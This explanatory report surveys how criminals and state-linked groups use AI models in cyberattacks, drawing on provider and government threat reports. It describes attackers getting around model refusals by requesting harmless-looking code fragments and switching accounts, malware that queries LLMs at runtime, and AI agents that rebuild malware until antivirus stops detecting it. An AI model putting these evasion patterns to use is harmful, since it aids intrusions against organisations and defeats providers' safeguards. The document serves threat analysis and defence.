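# Criminal and State Use of AI in Cyberattacks: What the Record Shows About Misuse Risk

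## What is being reported, and by whom

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work, from correcting the grammar of a fraudulent email to carrying out nearly the whole break-in. Most recent concern is about large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write computer code as well as prose.

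AI providers, security firms and government agencies publish what they learn about these attacks in threat-intelligence reports. Providers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run AI models and can see how their customers use them. Security firms investigate break-ins or analyse malicious software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came out two years after the company's first such report.

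Few people now doubt that attackers use AI. By September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, was ready to assume that all of them do, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. People still disagree about how much difference it makes, and whether the published cases point towards a catastrophe or towards more of the attacks that companies and governments already suffer.

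### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the attacker does there. It usually has five stages, which are easiest to follow in an invented example of an attack on a dental supplies wholesaler with eighty staff.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance from outside, finding the warehouse manager's name on the company's website and learning from an old job advertisement that staff can log in from home. The attacker then gains first entry through the wholesaler's staff login, using a password that the manager had also used on a shopping site, which leaked it years ago. The manager's account shows little besides stock levels, so the attacker has to spread inside the network. A colleague has left a list of passwords in a shared folder, and one of them belongs to the person who runs the whole network. With that password, the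 attacker can do real harm by copying the bank details of four thousand dental practices and locking the ordering system so that deliveries stop. Finally, the attacker tries to make money by demanding payment to unlock the system and keep the records private, and sells the records to other criminals if the wholesaler refuses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Most began with compromised logins. In one, at a business software company, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

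Each stage of an attack requires different skills, and a serious operation used to need several people to cover them. Much public worry is about one skill, writing code that exploits a software flaw. Anthropic thinks the larger risk is that AI can save an attacker labour at every stage.

### Criminals and states

Criminals mostly want money. In 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ranked ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment to unlock them, as the most pervasive cyber threat to British organisations. Its example was an attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service. These criminals tend to be opportunists who search widely for weak systems and attack whichever ones they find.

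State-linked groups, which investigators tie to a government, usually want information or access they can use to do damage later. They choose their victims, and government backing lets them pay for specialists and wait. Anthropic's report describes one group, which the company connects to Russian espionage, that went after more than twenty organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief, traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure to hostile states.

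Some attackers don't fit neatly into either the criminal or the state category. North Korea's state-backed hackers steal to raise revenue under sanctions. Hacktivists attack for political reasons, often with few resources. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic investigated were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. Investigators used to treat the quality of the work as a clue to who was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers that clue reliable because one person with AI can now produce work that once took a well-funded team.

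In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but thinks it is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

### Chatbots and agents

The attacker targeting the dental wholesaler might ask a chatbot to polish an email or explain an error message, but would then have to do the next step by hand and notice any mistakes in the chatbot's answer.

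An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by running tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. In a cyberattack, the attacker supplies the goal and the agent carries out the attempts, trying again after a failure. An attack framework is software that directs one or more agents through the stages of an intrusion, for instance by having a lead agent divide the work among others. Many of these frameworks began as tools for companies to test their own defences. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked one such framework to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted hidden back doors on three servers within 13 minutes.

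Reports differ on how far attackers have moved from the first kind of use to the second. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that the model was no longer merely a "passive advisor", but also that attackers, like everyone else, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. Four months later, Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations it described, while humans picked the targets and reviewed the results. The gap may partly reflect real change over the summer, but some of it is surely due to selection, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical misuse.

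### Three vantage points

No one who writes these reports sees a whole attack. What they can know depends on where they stand.

When an attacker uses Claude, Anthropic can examine what the attacker asked for and what the model did in response. This is some of the most direct evidence of AI use available. A provider can see much less of what happens to the victim. For example, Anthropic reports that one group reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but this doesn't establish how many records the group took. Anthropic also relays a claim by intruders at an energy company that they could control the current in customers' home car chargers.

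Providers also lose track of users who switch tools. OpenAI warns that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation, so each company may see only part of it. An attacker using a stolen account looks at first like the account's owner, and one hacktivist in Anthropic's report worked this way for a month. No provider monitors the use of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

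Incident responders, the specialists a company calls in after a break-in, can examine the victim's machines and establish what the intruder opened, changed and copied. They can often also tell that software was doing the work, because today's frameworks are fast and noisy. Identifying the model is harder because the attacker's exchanges with it usually run between the attacker's own computer and the provider, and leave nothing on the victim's network. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of published cases, 170 of 289 entries name no model.

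Attackers occasionally expose the missing evidence through carelessness. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. Google's analysts found stolen data on it, along with the framework, which the operator had connected to several models. Evidence that links an attacker's tools to stolen data is rare and more useful than most.

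Malware analysts have only the code, so they infer the use of AI from its style. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report described a criminal group's script for getting past the second login check on a widely used administration tool. The script had tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score that looked official. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack, though probably not Google's own model, Gemini.

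The second half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the first, because a script's style is good evidence of who wrote it but weak evidence of who had the idea. Google also argues that the flaw was the kind of logic error language models are good at noticing, but a skilled human could have noticed it too. *AI Hacking Incidents* makes a similar distinction when it grades cases. It counts a case as "confirmed" when a provider, victim, government or lead investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as platform records, and only as "strong" when a security firm infers AI use from the code.

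Some publishers combine several kinds of sources. Google runs an AI model and owns Mandiant, an incident-response firm. According to CyberInsider, Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 drew on Mandiant's investigations, the tracking of known groups and detections from Google's own platforms. Governments can add secret intelligence. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) draws on classified, industry, academic and open sources, so its evidence is broad, but outsiders can check only part of it. All of these publishers can report only activity that someone noticed.

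### Why hacking has so much of the record

People fear other misuses of AI at least as much as hacking, above all help with biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological misuse limited and contested, with many studies lacking peer review or replication. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice build such a weapon. Those safeguards are a reasonable precaution, but they are not evidence that attacks have occurred. On political manipulation, the same report finds real cases but no widespread use. Only AI-generated scams and fake images are documented about as extensively as hacking, and systematic data on them are also scarce.

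Hacking differs partly because it is so common. Horne counted 200 attacks linked to hostile states on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, excluding ordinary crime, so investigators do not have to wait years for an example when attackers try something new.

Hacking also happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can take part from beginning to end, and each step may leave a trace in somebody's logs. A would-be poisoner who gets good advice from a chatbot still needs a laboratory, and may fail there without anyone knowing. Many of the steps in a hack also pass through commercial AI services whose owners look for abuse. Those companies could see less of this activity if attackers switch to open models, and the NCSC already lists cheap, capable open models among the reasons for the recent growth in attacks.

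So hacking is the best area for checking fears about AI misuse against what has happened, but this does not mean it is the most dangerous kind of misuse.

### Uplift and the two readings

Everyone is trying to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. For the dental wholesaler's attacker, speed would mean getting from the old password to the bank details in an afternoon instead of a fortnight. Scale would mean robbing forty wholesalers in the same month. Depth would mean getting into the bank that handles the wholesaler's payments, which the attacker could not have done without AI.

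Nobody can observe uplift directly, because no attacker repeats the same crime without the AI for comparison. Every estimate depends on a judgement about what the attacker could have done without it.

The incremental reading is that AI makes known attacks faster and cheaper without changing the worst that attackers can do. It has plenty of official support. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, described the activity as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace (*CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse, 2026). If this reading is right, most victims in the next few years will be organisations that neglected basic security, and the largest single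 losses will be no greater than skilled human groups could already inflict.

On the growing-danger reading, the record shows attackers moving towards harm on a scale they could not reach before. Its supporters can cite the exposed server, where Google for the first time saw attackers use a framework that found and exploited flaws with no human involved. They can also cite capability tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). These are tests rather than attacks, but they are relevant to what attackers may do once they have equally capable models. If this reading is right, small groups will break into places that only states could reach, more attacks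 will use previously unknown flaws, and each attack will do more damage, including to hospitals and power supplies. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028.

The NCSC judged that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability, but in the same post credited them with an uplift in capability. Both can be true if a tool does only what an attacker could already do by hand, but the attacker lacked enough people to do it all.

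Its officials also differ in emphasis on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The agency's annual report, six weeks later, said that the structural advantage would remain with defenders, who own the systems and can change them, provided they invest in using it. The two views are compatible because Chismon was writing about the near term, but an advantage that takes effect later would do little for those attacked before then.

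Both readings predict more attacks, so a rising count doesn't show which is right. Damage, the kind of victim and the novelty of the method are better evidence. If a small gang used AI agents to bring down a well-defended hospital network through a previously unknown flaw, that would be much stronger evidence for the growing-danger reading than a thousand more break-ins at dental wholesalers that reused passwords, even if those break-ins caused greater total losses.

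## AI as an assistant to human hackers

Most attackers who use AI still do the hacking themselves. Google found in May 2026 that they use models much as office workers do, for research, translation, drafting and fixing code.

An attacker targeting a dental wholesaler might ask an AI model what the firm's stock software does, how a supplier would word a reminder about an unpaid invoice, and why a script for copying files keeps crashing. Any of these questions could come from the wholesaler's own staff, so it is hard for an AI company to spot this kind of use and hard to estimate how much it helps the attacker.

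### Five state-linked groups

OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024, when it and Microsoft named five state-linked groups that had been using OpenAI's models. Microsoft recognised the groups from infrastructure it already tracked and told OpenAI, which closed their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describe what each group wanted. Several wanted help with phishing, or sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password.

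| Group | Linked to | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine; help with basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of experts and institutes working on defence in Asia; text probably meant for phishing emails; explanations of publicly known software flaws; basic scripts |
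| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; app and web code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; translation, and text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Information on intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional politics; translation of technical papers; corrections to code; ways to hide software on a machine |

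Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary search engine use. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a particularly novel technique result from this use of AI, and OpenAI judged that its models offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with non-AI tools. Outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI had reached the same view.

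The five groups in the disclosure were a small sample of the roughly 160 state groups Microsoft was tracking at the time, and Microsoft already knew their infrastructure. The disclosure is good evidence of what early users tried, but much weaker evidence of the most a capable group could have done with the same models.

### OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 some of the requests had become more technical. OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking developer who was using ChatGPT to build malicious software for Windows and hiding it in a fake copy of an aiming tool for video gamers. The developer opened a new account for each small improvement and abandoned it after one conversation. The program, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, could steal saved passwords and give an attacker remote access to the victim's machine. Plenty of older malware could do the same, and OpenAI saw no sign that ScopeCreep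 had spread widely. OpenAI concluded that the developer was trying to work faster. The developer had pasted code and error messages into the chats, which let OpenAI see the operation while it was still small. The site hosting the fake tool removed it.

OpenAI also banned accounts connected to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The account users looked up American special forces, satellite ground stations and military networks, and asked for help with server set-up and password-guessing scripts. One user was researching how to make a language model run security tests by itself, as an agent. Other attackers later used agents of roughly this design. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these groups anything they could not have found in public sources.

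In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. By then it had disrupted more than 40 networks engaged in hacking, scams or propaganda.

The most revealing of the full report's three hacking cases is a Chinese-language operation that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to OpenAI, the operators had ChatGPT write short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics and conference organisers, then asked it to adjust the tone and regional wording. They still left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also discussed encryption in detail with the model, but then protected their malware's messages with a single fixed key. OpenAI thought they wanted "incremental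 efficiency" in work they already did.

A Russian-speaking criminal developer was refused after asking outright for malicious programs. The developer then asked for pieces of code that were individually harmless, and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another case, Korean-language accounts each kept to one narrow task, such as drafting phishing emails about cryptocurrency. The activity resembled a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign.

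These cases support the October finding, but OpenAI could see only part of what the hackers did. It could not follow the Russian-speaking developer's code after it left ChatGPT. The Chinese-language operators were also looking into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that hackers learned nothing new from its products.

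OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) does not settle whether the October finding still holds. Its cases are romance scams, a fake legal service for fraud victims, propaganda campaigns, and probably Chinese accounts that drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI labels none of them a hacking operation, and its summary does not revisit the question of new capability. The October finding is best read as a judgement about the models of 2025. It would be a mistake to assume that it applies to current models, given the AI-run operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

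### Fake IT workers

North Korea was placing its own people in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities well before chatbots existed. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) estimated that the workers sent home hundreds of millions of dollars a year and submitted tens of thousands of job applications a month. Some have extorted their employers after being found out. The scheme also gives North Korea access to company systems without a break-in, because employers give the workers logins.

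AI now helps with nearly every step. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes how a group it calls Jasper Sleet uses models to invent plausible names, pick out the skills listed in a job advertisement and tailor a false identity to match. The group uses a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces on stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to mask their accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers use AI to answer colleagues' messages and to write code they might struggle with alone.

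In earlier cases, OpenAI saw the operators use its models to write false work histories by hand. By June 2025 they were trying to generate résumés automatically, but they still needed people. Some of the applicants appeared to be contractors in Africa, and the operators were recruiting Americans to receive company laptops and keep them running.

OpenAI could not judge how well any of this worked, and the income figures don't separate AI's contribution from what North Korea was already earning. AI has made an old scheme cheaper for the North Korean government to run, without giving it a new capability. But it might well give one to a programmer whose English was too poor to pass an interview, since it may determine whether he gets the job.

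### A force multiplier

Microsoft gave a broadly similar account of hackers in general in March 2026. It said that most malicious use of AI consists of producing text, code or media, and that AI acts as a "force multiplier" while people keep control of the goals, the targets and the decision to attack.

Much of the help AI gives hackers comes after the break-in. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to work out which machines matter and which accounts can reach them, and a model can summarise the technical records that contain the answer. It can then sort the stolen files. The wholesaler's attacker had the records of four thousand dental practices and, instead of reading them, could ask a model which were the most damaging and how large a ransom to demand. Microsoft regards this as a faster way of doing what intruders already did.

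It had seen early experiments with agents and with malware that queries a model while running, but no large-scale use of agents, mainly, it said, because they were unreliable and difficult to use in operations. But one North Korean group, Coral Sleet, had used agent tools to prepare lures from start to finish, including fake company websites and the servers behind them.

### Does AI make phishing work better?

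Phishing is one of the few areas where researchers have compared attacks made with and without AI. Microsoft reported in 2025 that 54% of people clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for standard ones, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. These figures match the results of an experiment on 101 volunteers, but they appear in a report full of Microsoft's own data on real attacks, so readers could easily mistake them for measurements of real attacks.

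Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited volunteers mainly around universities for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* and rewarded them with a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25, sent each person a phishing email and recorded who clicked the link.

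| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. Its profiles were accurate and useful 88% of the time, and it found the wrong person 4% of the time. In similar studies a year earlier, AI had needed human help to do as well as experts.

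Microsoft's 4.5-fold increase is for AI over a generic scam email, and human experts beat that email by just as much. The experiment shows that a well-aimed email works far better than a generic one, and that AI can now write well-aimed emails. The groups were too small to show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person, less persuasive, or equally so. Three people clicked on the generic email and about fourteen clicked in each of the other groups, so either AI or the experts could have had a real advantage of 20 percentage points that the experiment didn't detect.

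AI's clearest advantage was in saving labour. When the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for about four cents. But the human experts in the experiment did not research each person. They sent their whole group a single message advertising research jobs, and it did as well as the individually researched emails. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared message would work less well on a more varied audience. That is plausible, since almost any student might want a research job, but they did not test it. An attacker whose targets are all alike may gain little from having AI research each one.

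The click rates may be too high or too low. People who have signed up for marketing emails may be more willing than most to open an email from a stranger. But only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any sign of activity after signing up, so the rate among those who saw the email may have been higher. The fifty-fold increase in profit comes from the study's economic analysis of attacks on large audiences, not from data on criminals' actual profits.

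Better evidence will be hard to get, because criminals don't publish their click rates and researchers cannot easily justify sending tailored attacks to people who haven't agreed to take part. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), participants instead judged how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked. This method can test whether the emails are convincing, but not how many busy people would fall for them in practice.

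Clicking a phishing link is also only the start of an attack. Microsoft says that modern multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, cuts the risk of a stolen account by more than 99%. AI may also improve spam filters. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, though the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

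Writing quality may not be what limits most attackers. In 2025, the break-in method that Microsoft's security experts reported most often to customers was ClickFix, which tricks people into running the attacker's code on their own computers, often through a fake error message. AI could improve the wording, but the trick works without AI. OpenAI noticed something similar in propaganda. AI-written posts from the same batch got either tens of thousands of views or almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the text.

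### Saved time and new capability

When OpenAI reports that a model gave an attacker no new capability, it often means that the attacker could have got the same help from public sources. That comparison is sensible if the worry is that a model will reveal a secret, but it does not measure uplift, because an attacker without AI might never have got around to finding those sources.

The phishing experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. AI did nothing that a human expert couldn't do, so by OpenAI's test it added no capability. Yet researching and writing 10,000 personal emails by hand, at 34 minutes each, would take one person about three years of full-time work, more than any sensible criminal would take on. With AI, the same emails would cost four cents each, or $400 in total, which almost any criminal could afford.

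Saving attackers time will lead to more victims if they were limited by the work of writing emails, but it may not if they were limited by multifactor authentication or a shortage of people to launder the money. Microsoft's March report credits AI with reducing the expertise an attack requires as well as the time. AI may therefore help beginners do things they would otherwise have given up on, while experts only save time.

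The reports from 2024 and 2025 are decent evidence that chatbots had not made the attackers they describe more dangerous than the best human hackers, which fits the incremental reading. But they are poor evidence that uplift was low, because OpenAI kept finding that attackers gained speed, and its reports track accounts rather than victims, so they cannot show how many extra break-ins the saved time made possible.

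## AI inside malware and in avoiding detection

Since 2025, some attackers have written malicious software (malware) that contacts an AI model while running on the victim's machine. Others use AI during development, to disguise malware before an attack or to rebuild it after security software has caught it.

Security software catches malware mainly in two ways. It can compare files with signatures, which are fingerprints of known malicious code, or it can watch what programs do, which is called behavioural detection. Suppose the dental wholesaler's attacker disguises malware as an update for the warehouse label printer. A signature will stop it only if someone has already found that code. Behavioural detection can stop it when the "update" starts reading the passwords saved in the manager's browser.

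### How malware consults a model

Malware that uses a model carries a written request and an access key, which identifies a customer's account to the provider. Once it is running, it sends the request to the model over the internet and runs the code or commands the model returns, whereas ordinary malware carries all its instructions with it.

When malware gets its harmful code from a language model as it runs, the model's replies vary slightly, so the code may differ from one machine to the next. An analyst who obtains the malware file won't find that code in it. If the malware also sends the model a description of the machine, the model can tailor the code to it.

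Malware that gets its instructions from an online AI model depends on systems the attacker doesn't control. It gets no instructions without a connection, and a warehouse computer that starts contacting an AI service may look odd to whoever runs the network. The provider can read the requests and close the account, which cuts off every copy of the malware that uses the same key. The model may also return a faulty command when no human is there to notice.

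Attackers whose malware relies on an AI model can use a stolen API key, which puts someone else's account at risk instead of their own. They can also run an open-weight model on their own server, which leaves no account to close, though defenders can still block the server. Putting the model on the victim's machine would remove the need for a connection, but capable models are large, and few office computers could run one unnoticed. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed public case of malware that worked this way.

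Researchers have gone further than criminals in putting AI inside malware. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) that learns as it spreads. According to *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, 2026), it used an open model on a single graphics processor, so no provider could have shut it off. The researchers built it to help people prepare for such malware, and it is not evidence that any attacker has one.

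### The families found so far

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found malware that used language models while running, for the first time in its work. It has since described more families of such malware, or sets of closely related malicious programs.

| Family | What the AI did | Used on real victims? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrote the malware's own code | No, experimental |
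| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Wrote commands for collecting documents | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searched the victim's machine for passwords and keys | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | Wrote the code for the next step of the infection | Probably not, a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Chose where to tap on a phone's screen | Google named no victims |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless filler code before the attack | Yes, in Ukraine |

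The developer of the PROMPTFLUX malware wanted it to keep sending its code to Gemini for rewriting, in one version every hour, so that antivirus software would never recognise it. But the developer had disabled a self-rewriting function in the code that Google examined, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. Tony Gee, an expert quoted by Assured Intelligence (2025), said that PROMPTFLUX didn't work because Gemini lacked knowledge of how to evade antivirus software. That may be true of the model it used, a small, fast version of Gemini 1.5, but newer models are much better at writing code.

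The design has another weakness that a better model would not fix. Each new version must keep the access key and the rewriting function to be able to rewrite itself again. Closing the account behind a key would therefore stop every version that uses that key from changing further.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google observed querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim generated images, it sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model hosted on the platform Hugging Face, and received commands for recording the machine's details and copying documents. The malware ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google thinks it used stolen access tokens to query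 the model.

The attacks had real victims, but the AI did little for the attackers. Any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware, as spies have done for decades. Using a model made the commands vary slightly and kept them out of the malware file, but APT28 risked the model making a mistake or Hugging Face canceling the tokens. The group kept developing the malware, so it presumably saw some promise in it.

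The QUIETVAULT malware stole developers' access tokens for two code-sharing services, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. This meant the attackers did not need to supply their own model or account. More than half of the leading scanners still detected it, according to Assured Intelligence.

HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, used Gemini to write the part of its code that fetches and starts another malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that such a request is not malicious by itself. One of the Russian-speaking developers in OpenAI's reports had used the same tactic by hand. All the HONESTCUE samples came from a single account on VirusTotal, a site where people check files against many antivirus products. Google suspected that the malware came from one person or a small group of modest skill who were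 still testing the idea.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program first identified by the Slovak security firm ESET, can more plausibly be called adaptive than the others. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and the model returns the place to tap or swipe. Phones differ in layout, so a fixed list of positions would often miss. The first reports described it doing this for a modest purpose, to keep the malicious app open. But the operators supply the goal separately, and Google Threat Intelligence Group believes they could set it other tasks. They can also send it a new access key remotely, so closing one account may only delay them. Google disabled the assets behind it and found no copies in its app store.

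Russia-linked intruders used two cruder programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Neither appears to contact a model while running. Instead, AI was used beforehand to write harmless filler code to hide the harmful code. LONGSTREAM's filler checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. CANFAIL still contains the model's comments explaining which parts do nothing, which could help an analyst identify the filler. Google did not report how many machines were infected or whether the filler had fooled any security product. This method needs no key or connection to an AI service, which may be why it was in use while PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment.

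### How much reaches victims

A collection of samples can make AI malware look more common than it is if it includes research prototypes. Google's November list included PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write its code as it runs. Researchers at New York University built it as a prototype, and ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

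Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tried to measure how often AI-related malware reaches real targets. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with any connection to AI and looked for them on customers' machines. It found only 12, and Palo Alto Networks' products blocked them all. The others were mostly demonstrations, tests of security products, and ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product.

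Unit 42 described none of the 12 as using an AI model while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe was written partly by an AI model. Its developer built all seven within six days, which suggests that AI speeds up the work. The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations.

These figures are useful for the malware of early 2025 but much less useful for judging malware that changes. Unit 42 searched for the exact fingerprints of 405 files, so it would have missed a rewritten copy of any of them. Its records from customers' machines end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Unit 42 was also evaluating its own company's products.

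Unit 42's leaders sound more worried about AI than its malware study would suggest. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, called AI "a generational shift in cybersecurity". His team based that view on its own tests of frontier models and on attackers' use of commercial AI tools. This evidence is a better guide to future attacks than a count of old malware files, though a company that sells protection has reason to stress the danger.

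Google concluded in February 2026 that experiments with AI-enabled malware had brought no revolutionary change. That still seems right for malware that queries a model while running on the victim's machine. The more serious development is that attackers can now use AI agents to rework malware before it reaches the victim.

### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for the Russian espionage operation that stole the drone vision system. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

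The group had two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a password stealer and a phishing platform. Its AI agents watched for signs that security products had started to detect the malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group then put the new version on temporary servers for victims to download. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

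This arrangement avoids most of the drawbacks of putting a model inside malware. The finished program needs no access key and sends no requests to an AI provider. Anthropic could not switch off malware that the agents had already built, even by stopping the group's use of Claude.

Microsoft (2026) had described part of the same operation in July. The attackers had taken control of guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and other venues, and sent travellers to pages that offered fake software updates. Microsoft saw them rapidly reworking their main spying program. A second program, which stole passwords, contained comments explaining the author's choices, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft thought AI might have written this second program. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but Microsoft examined the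 malware itself.

Some of the more than 20 target organisations may have appeared only in the group's plans, but the group did take mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

It is less clear how much rebuilding the malware contributed to this. The intruders entered the North African agency with stolen login details. They took the mail by tricking people into approving the attackers' own sign-in on a genuine Microsoft page. Neither method depends on getting a malicious file past antivirus software. The rebuilt malware may have mattered more for the hotel guests, but Anthropic did not say how many devices were infected or how often the agents had to rebuild it.

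Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common such operations are either. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company published no broader figures on the misuse it detects.

### Who pays for detection

According to Anthropic, espionage groups used to build their own tools and use them until defenders found them and wrote signatures. Building new tools took time and skilled staff, so a signature slowed the group down as well as blocking one file.

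If agents can rebuild a tool after defenders catch it, the attacker loses little, while defenders have to find and analyse each new version. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but it says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. It also introduces the case as a threat to defences that rely on "static detections alone", which means signatures.

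The claim remains theoretical because nobody has published the figures that would settle it: how long the agents took to rebuild a detected tool, and how long defenders took to catch the new version. Microsoft's observation of rapid changes supports Anthropic's side. But ReversingLabs, a security firm, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report came out. That is weaker counterevidence given that Microsoft had published fingerprints of two of the programs six weeks before the report. Defenders plainly could find the malware, but that doesn't show how many victims it reached first or how many versions they missed.

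The restriction to signatures matters more. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, argues that the security industry has already dealt with malware that changes its appearance (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*). He says that self-rewriting malware is decades old, and that criminals can buy good versions of it that don't use AI. By his account, security firms responded by moving to behavioural detection, which looks for actions that malware must take however often its code changes, such as opening the files it steals.

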